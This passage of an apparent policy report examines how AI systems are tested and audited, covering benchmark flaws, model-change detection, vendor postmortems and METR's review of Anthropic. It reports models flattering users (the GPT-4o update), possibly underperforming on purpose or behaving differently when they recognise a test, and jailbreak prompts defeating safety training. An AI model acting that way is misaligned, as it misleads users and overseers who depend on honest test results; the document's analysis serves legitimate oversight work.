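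A firm that wants no more than one misdirected reply in 10,000 would need data from the far end of that curve, where METR has almost none. In an article on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty if the measurement is to work. If 2% were impossible, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

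Readers can also easily mistake the horizon for the time a model can work unsupervised. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a customer who needed only the tasks it always failed would have got nothing from it.

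### Twenty-seven hours, give or take

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's finding that by November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks in the same update that a program cannot score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. So a model can have a 27-hour horizon on one kind of task and fall short of a competent person on another, and a standard that required only the time horizon would not capture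 that shortfall.

METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models it was testing. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The margin of error is wide when a model completes nearly every task, because only the few failures show where its limit is.

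Adding long tasks is expensive. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, and some of the attempts would fail. At the start of 2026, METR had human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and experts had estimated the times for the other 26.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that the analysis did not test.

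Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the logarithmic scale of METR's curve, which assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian dropped this assumption and analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model could therefore get from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to get from 30 minutes to five hours.

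A bigger doubt is whether the horizons apply to work outside the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the horizons from a separate index of AI capability instead of using METR's measurements. But METR would expect some gap, because its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and it has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It also measured horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on software tasks.

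For an auditor, the trend is the most dependable part of METR's figures. They are good evidence that a model released this winter can do much longer software tasks than one released last winter, but poor evidence of whether a model is above or below a threshold such as 24 hours.

### Changing the ruler

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, or 55%, when METR revised the tasks and moved to different testing software. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. If a standard had required a new audit whenever a model's time horizon rose by half, GPT-5 would have needed one in January 2026 even though the model itself had not changed.

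METR added 73 tasks to its original 170, removed 15 and updated 53. It usually removed or changed a task because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. Although METR had built the original collection with some care and had preferred quality to quantity, 40% of the tasks needed removal or correction. The revision also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it concluded from the revision that it is important to define which tasks a test is meant to represent.

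The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which is reassuring about the method but shows how wide the intervals were. METR retested 14 models on the revised tasks and published both sets of results, so readers can see how much of a difference comes from the test. An auditor who changes tests between January and February should likewise run both tests on both versions of the model, to tell whether a change in the results comes from the model or the test.

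### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also become less reliable without being changed. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model solves a problem if its fix to the code passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after people had checked the problems to remove impossible ones, and developers soon reported scores on it when announcing nearly every new model.

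OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended a different benchmark. Scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining problems were too hard for the models or were broken. It examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions.

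Those percentages come to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the collection. A model that solved every problem correctly could have scored as little as 84%. The best models already scored close to that, so small differences between them may have had more to do with guessing what the tests required than with programming ability.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in their training data. This raises scores, whereas the faulty tests lower them, and the final percentage doesn't show how far the two errors cancel out. An auditor who saw a rise from 80% to 85% would not know whether the new model was better at programming or had memorized more of the answers.

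In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI now labels the test as flawed. Epoch's own results may also not be comparable with those a developer announces, which could come from different problems, a different harness or both. Epoch uses only the 484 problems it could get to work on its computers, and it made major improvements to its harness in February 2026.

Keeping the questions secret protects against leaks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that for ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, the organisers report the best scores only on restricted sets of tasks, one of them fully private. At least two members of the public solved each task, which helps confirm that the tasks are possible. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for faults. They could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems. A standard that requires secret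 questions should also require a second, independent body to inspect them.

Keeping test tasks private also doesn't stop models from improving on them. The winning score on private tasks in ARC Prize's annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% the same year. Within about a year, these tests lost most of their power to distinguish between leading models, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years.

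### What a score is supposed to measure

A test can have sound questions, a fixed setup and no leaks, and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review led from Oxford, applied the idea to AI, with 29 expert reviewers examining 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences.

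The review breaks construct validity into parts, illustrated here with a test of whether the email assistant keeps confidences. The test should look like a test of confidentiality to someone who knows the job (face validity). It should cover all the important ways the assistant could fail, not only misdirected replies (content validity). Its scores should agree with those of other confidentiality tests (convergent validity) and should not merely track scores for something else, such as fluent writing (discriminant validity). They should also match outside evidence, such as the number of client complaints (criterion validity).

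The reviewers found problems in how benchmarks defined what they measured, chose tasks and scored answers. These problems weakened the claims that researchers based on the benchmarks. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models, so an auditor who picked one at random would probably get a score with no margin of error. The review covers research papers, whose authors may have wanted only to show that a new kind of test was possible, but it still fairly represents the benchmarks a standards committee would have to choose from.

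*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how to check some of this with data. Unlike height, mathematical reasoning can't be measured directly, but there are many tests of it. In the simplest statistical model, a test score is x = λc + e, where c is the underlying ability, λ is how strongly the score depends on it, and e is everything else, including error. If several tests measure the same ability, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other across language models than with scores on tests of other abilities.

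The second condition is hard to apply to AI, because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Scores in mathematics and translation rise together from one generation to the next, even though the tests are meant to measure different abilities. Comparing models of similar size and age would help, but it would leave few models to compare.

Even evidence that a set of tests measures one ability would not settle which abilities general AI needs. SC 42's definition requires a "broad range of tasks", and METR's experience suggests that the choice of tasks can change the result a good deal. A test could use jobs that people pay for and count more valuable jobs as harder. But METR notes that when OpenAI tried a collection of paid software jobs, a job's price had no correlation with a model's chance of completing it, for reasons METR's author still doesn't know.

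### The same test in different hands

When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a free program from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks with both. The table gives their time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
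| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria in a test that compared scores task by task. METR suspects that something in its prompts or harness suited them. The other differences, including the large one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, could be due to chance. With the revised tasks, three models' horizons differed by no more than three minutes between the two programs. Agreement is unlikely to get much closer than this, since the same organisation ran both versions.

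Governments have tried harder experiments through the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began with a 2024 pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's open models. In a larger exercise led by Singapore, participants from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested two open models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about matters such as privacy and violent crime, and both people and a language model scored the answers.

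The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. But when the teams compared the automatic scoring with human judgement, its reliability also varied. If the scoring program is stricter in French than in Telugu, a model with equally good safeguards in both will look worse in French. The participants concluded that such tests need translations suited to the local culture, scoring instructions that somebody has tried to break, and clearer rules for the human reviewers. A later exercise tested AI agents in the same way, covering data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks.

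A standard could borrow a practice from other laboratories and have two auditors each score the same few hundred stored answers before they test a new assistant. If they disagree on 5% of these answers, a difference of two percentage points between their reports means very little, and neither should use it to pass or fail a product.

### Models that recognise a test

All these experiments assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. But models may behave differently when they detect a test. A score can then be precise and repeatable but still not reflect ordinary use, and running more trials won't fix this.

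Some evaluators now check whether models deliberately underperform. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was probably not doing so. This conclusion relied partly on the developer's word, because METR used OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model and its training. METR expected its approach to need considerable work as models became more capable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

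There is no accepted estimate of how much a model's recognition of a test distorts its score. Until there is one, auditors can state in their report that they assume the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use, list the evidence for this assumption and disclose how much of that evidence came from the developer. For the email assistant, samples of real correspondence would provide some independent evidence, at least about common faults.

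### What a standard could require of a test today

A committee could start by requiring every test report to name the model version, reasoning effort, memory, tools, prompts, limits and number of runs in enough detail for a competent outsider to repeat the work. Where the result depends heavily on the harness, the report would give at least two results, as ARC Prize now does, one with a common harness and one with either the strongest harness or the one customers use. Developers may object that this exposes trade secrets, but they could give auditors the full details and publish a summary.

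The report would also give a margin of error and explain what it includes. METR's intervals cover the choice of tasks and chance variation between runs, but not all of the uncertainty in the human times. A report on the email assistant might give the result as "one misdirected reply in 4,000, with a 95% interval from one in 700 to one in 160,000, excluding errors by the scoring program". A single failure in 4,000 independent trials gives roughly this interval, and a customer could see from it that the test cannot show whether the assistant meets a target of one in 10,000.

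At least some of the questions would be private. One named body would keep them secret, and another would check that they are fair. The report would give the public and private scores separately, because a model that does much better on the public questions may have seen them before.

Finally, the test would have its own expiry date, separate from the certificate's. Judging by ARC-AGI-2, a year seems too long. The test should expire sooner if the questions leak, if an inspection finds more than a stated share of them faulty, or if the best models score so highly that most of their remaining errors come from faults in the test. Before replacing the test, the auditor would run the old and new tests on the same model.

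None of these rules needs a pass mark or a minimum number of prompts, so SC 42 could include them all in ISO/IEC 42119-8, its planned document on testing generative AI, without reversing its decision to keep that document qualitative.

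## What has been observed when deployed AI systems changed

The developer of a deployed model may change it between one request and the next without telling customers, so they can't keep the model fixed while they vary the test, as researchers can in a laboratory. Since 2023 outsiders have tried to detect such changes, at first by asking a model the same questions a few months apart and later with statistical tests cheap enough to run every hour. Developers have also published accounts of several changes that went wrong.

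### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They gave both versions of each model the same questions on eight tasks. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
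|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Answers a sensitive question directly | 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Answers it after a prompt designed to defeat its safety training | 78 | 31 | 100 | 96 |
| Writes code that runs as delivered | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| Writes code that runs once the extra text is gone | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |

Some differences between versions of a model are due to chance. When Chen and colleagues gave the same version of GPT-3.5 an opinion survey twice, its answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of its answers changed. An average score can also hide changes. GPT-4's score on the American medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% in March to 82.4% in June, but 12.2% of its answers were different, so the June version had corrected some mistakes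 and made new ones.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the widespread reading of the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. They argued that a model's behaviour can change without any loss of capability. A model gets its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to repeat regularly and can bring out an ability or suppress it. The code results fit this explanation. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running as delivered, but the programs had improved.

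The result on prime numbers was more disputed. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had mostly switched from always guessing "prime" to always guessing "composite". In a later version, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the March model still did much better.

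The two findings are compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, which make up about 95% of the composite numbers in the range. Many of these are recognisable from their last digit, and the March model could probably recognise such easy cases. The June model usually gave a one-word answer, even when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

The ability was still there in June, but that would not have helped a customer whose software broke. An auditor, though, should distinguish between a lost ability and a change in behavior that breaks software, and should choose prompts that suit the purpose of the audit, as with the test setups for ARC-AGI-3.

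Customers could avoid the June changes for a while by requesting the March version by name. They cannot do this when a developer changes the model behind a single name. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over several months and found that its performance changed in steps. Its score on a reading test, for example, fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more worrying case. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. According to the same paper, none of these studies states the resolution of its measurement, so an auditor who found no change could not say how large a change the test might have missed.

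### Which model is answering?

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for customers who can see a model's answers but not the model. They tried it on Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Many companies sell access to these models, and some compress them to save money, which can alter the answers. The test has five steps:

1. The tester chooses 25 prompts, each of which asks the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia text.
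2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and another ten from the company's service.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions where both have the same character.
4. The program calculates D = A + B − 2C, where A is the average match between two trusted answers, B is the average match between two of the company's answers, and C is the average match between a trusted answer and one of the company's.
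5. The program repeats the calculation many times with both sets of answers taken from the trusted copy, which shows how large D can get by chance. If the real D is larger than 99% of these values, the tester concludes that the company is serving something different.

If both sets come from the same model, A, B and C are about equal and D is close to zero. If not, the company's answers resemble one another more than they resemble the trusted ones, and D rises. In simulations that allowed 5% false alarms, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

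In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one company's service for one model) from nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's original weights. The test had a false-alarm rate of 1%, so fewer than one such result would be expected by chance. Each audit cost under a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model gave answers about as far from the original's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would change the answers. Liang, one of Gao's co-authors, is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper declares this interest.

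Different answers aren't necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. The test also needs a reference, and outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT or Claude, so they can only compare the service with its own earlier answers.

### Hourly checks for 14 cents a year

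*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper signal. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible token before choosing one. Some services reveal the highest of these probabilities. The paper's tracker sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the logarithms of the probabilities. These values vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the server handles other people's requests at the same time, so the tracker compares averages over many requests.

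To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 slightly altered versions of each of five small models. The last column in the table is the probability that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume one round of sampling an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost per year | Detection |
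|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | Text of the answers | $146 | 0.670 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text of the answers | $332 | 0.878 |
| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities | $0.14 | 0.915 |

Gao and colleagues' test does badly here because many of the alterations were tiny. It reliably detected deletions only when about half of the weights were missing, whereas the tracker could do so when only about one in a thousand was missing.

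Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with published weights, whose users might have expected more stability. No independent record exists to confirm these changes, although they deliberately set a high threshold for reporting one. They also asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

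The tracker needs the probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a widely used gateway, reveal them. A company could also evade the tracker by recognising the lone "x" and answering it from an old copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test without such a recognisable pattern. According to *DiFR* (2025), the test requests one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then works out where the service's answer ranks among them. If both come from the same model, the ranks should be evenly spread. The need for a trusted copy again rules out most outsiders who want to check a closed model.

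Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, worked without the probabilities or the copy by looking for prompts on which two tokens tie for the model's highest score. The probability of choosing the first token is 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)), where g is its lead over the second in the model's internal scoring and T is the temperature, a setting for randomness. When the tokens are tied, the model chooses each half the time. If an update gives the first token a lead of just 0.01 and the temperature is 0.001, the model will choose it 99.995% of the time. On most other prompts, one token is already well ahead, so the same update would have no visible effect.

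To find undecided prompts, the tester sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that receive more than one answer. For most commercial services, this takes fewer than 1,500 requests. The method performs about as well as those that use probabilities, and it costs roughly a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only text.

None of these methods shows what changed or whether the change matters. The most sensitive ones can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which would rarely justify suspending a certificate. Like Richter and colleagues' betting method, they work best as a cheap screen before a fuller test. If the system is an agent, the fuller test has to cover its actions as well as its words. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same family of statistics to an agent's choice of tools. An auditor could use this method to check whether the email assistant has begun sending messages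 it used to leave as drafts.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the likely cause was a combination of training changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

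The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to release the update. It now says this was the wrong decision. The trial users' approval was weak evidence because people tend to like flattery.

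User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

### Faults in the servers behind Claude

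In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run its models:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and extended it to most platforms by 16 September.
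- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting, deployed on 25 August, occasionally made unlikely tokens very probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- **Lost tokens.** New code for choosing tokens, deployed on 25 or 26 August, exposed an error in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic reversed this change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

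Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, but these did not reveal the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users noticed the faults first, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and the faults affected different people at different times. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

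### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three overlapping causes. One was that on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly less intelligent but much faster answers, and Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product. Users disliked the result, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

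On 26 March Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also deleted reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic did not fix it until 10 April. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

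The third change, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. The change had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, one showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

According to InfoQ (2026), one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in that analysis, but the symptoms match closely. The problem was visible in session files, but a tracker that sent prompts to Anthropic's API every hour would have missed it because the API was unaffected.

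### Which audits could have caught these changes

The table gives a judgement on each of the seven changes, based on the developers' accounts. It counts the days from first release to repair, with a range where Anthropic made the repair in stages.

| Change | Days | Annual audit | Audit at each release | Daily automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 5 | Only in the records afterwards | Yes, with a test for flattery | Yes, with a test for flattery |
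| Claude: misrouted requests | 30–42 | Only in the records afterwards | Unlikely, since a later change in traffic made it worse | Not at 0.8% of requests; possibly at 16% |
| Claude: corrupted output | 8 | Only in the records afterwards | Only if a change of server settings counts as a release | Yes, with a search for stray characters in a large sample |
| Claude: lost tokens | 9–18 | Only in the records afterwards | Only if new server code counts as a release | Possibly, though the fault came and went |
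| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | 34 | Yes, from the record of settings | Yes, but someone has to decide how much loss is acceptable | Yes, by checking the setting |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 15 | Only in the records afterwards | Only with a test that leaves a session idle for an hour | Only with the same test |
| Claude Code: shorter answers | 4 | Only in the records afterwards | Yes, with a wide enough set of tests | Yes, by checking the prompt or running thousands of tasks |

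If an auditor tested each product on one random day a year, the chance of testing while a given fault was present would range from about 1% for the shortest fault to 12% for the longest. The auditor could still check whether the developer had removed the cause, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires. In these cases, that would mean checking that OpenAI had added a test for flattery and that Anthropic had started running quality tests on its live servers, as each had promised.

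Whether an audit at each release would have covered these changes depends on what counts as a release. Only the GPT-4o update changed a model's weights. The limit on answer length arrived on the same day as a new model, so an audit of that model might have covered it. The other five changed settings or software around an existing model, so a rule requiring audits only for new models would have missed them.

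Daily tests would need to be large to catch the subtler faults. Suppose a misrouted request fails 20 percentage points more often than a normal one. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.16 points, which no practical daily test would detect. If 16% are misrouted, it rises by 3.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 80% to 77%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a tester needs about 2,900 independent tasks for each version. The tasks should also run as separate conversations, because follow-up messages to Claude usually went to the same server as the first one.

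### What only the developer could see

An outsider could notice that Claude's answers had got worse, but could not tell that 16% of requests were going to the wrong servers. Only Anthropic could connect the increase in complaints on 29 August with a routine change made the same day, and even its staff did not do so immediately. At OpenAI, the testers' doubts and the results of the user trial were internal until the company published them. An auditor would need access to change logs, routing records, test results and written objections from staff, as well as the model.

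Developers also have a limited view. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict when engineers can read users' conversations, which protected users but slowed the investigation. Both companies depended on user reports, but users tend to report what annoys them, so complaints are a poor way to discover a change that makes a model more dangerous but no less pleasant to use. The published incidents are probably a biased sample for the same reason, and no outside auditor has confirmed the developers' explanations.

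NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops with government and outside experts. It divides monitoring into six kinds, covering a system's functions, infrastructure, interactions with people, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. Infrastructure received relatively little attention in both the workshops and the papers, although it was the source of all three Claude faults in 2025.

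Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, agreed baselines, and thresholds for deciding when a deviation calls for action. They also asked how monitoring differs from an audit and whether "continuous" really means continuous. Rao and colleagues record these as open questions and do not recommend a frequency. The seven changes fit Brundage and colleagues' proposal to run different checks on different schedules. Cost is another reason to vary the schedules. Software can compare a system prompt or a default setting with the approved version every minute at almost no cost, but a test with thousands of programming tasks may be affordable only after a change or an alarm.

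## Audits of AI companies and products so far

Outsiders have seldom seen the internal records they would need to audit a frontier developer. The deepest outside review on record ran from August to October 2026, when METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. New York City and the European Union legally require certain companies to undergo yearly audits, although neither had a settled technical standard when its requirement began.

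It is debatable whether METR's work counts as auditing. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied ever meaning to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. ISO/IEC 17000 partly supports METR's position, because an audit needs requirements that exist before it starts, and METR's main study at Anthropic started from a question. But a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report had a threshold in the company's own safety policy to check against, which is something like a requirement.

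### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

If AI does much of the work of building better AI, models could improve faster than people can check them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy therefore has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), to meet the threshold the company must observe or expect capabilities to be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI rather than another input, such as extra computing power.

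METR spent eleven weeks estimating how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic shared metrics from two stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from METR's report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

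The public evidence is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. A ratio of 1.9 means that if the score used to rise 10 points a year, it now rises 19.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
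| Same index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Judgement of most of METR's team, using all the evidence | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It does not account for the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty, which affects the result much more. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. It suggested that the figure with all developers included may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

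The index also depends on data about models that the public cannot use. As Mowshowitz points out, these internal models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump and then continued at its old pace, which the released models alone could suggest. Adding them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier. METR dated the internal models by when most employees could start using them. An audit triggered only by public releases would have missed some of the models that were already helping with the research.

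METR is less sure why progress sped up. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and it thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated that the best internal model multiplied their own work by about twelve on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

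Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report, tried a rough consistency check. Capability depends on both computing power and researchers' ideas, so doubling overall progress through ideas alone would require ideas to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding ideas takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power keeps growing as before, labour has to grow by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. That is close to the staff's figure of twelve, but the model is so simple that five or 20 would not have looked absurd either.

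### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Cotra, the removed evidence included the reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the acceleration. Mowshowitz says it also included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

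The agreement did protect METR in one way, by letting it disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This is a commercial reason, but it is also a safety reason if faster AI research is dangerous. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and it did not endorse the company's reasoning.

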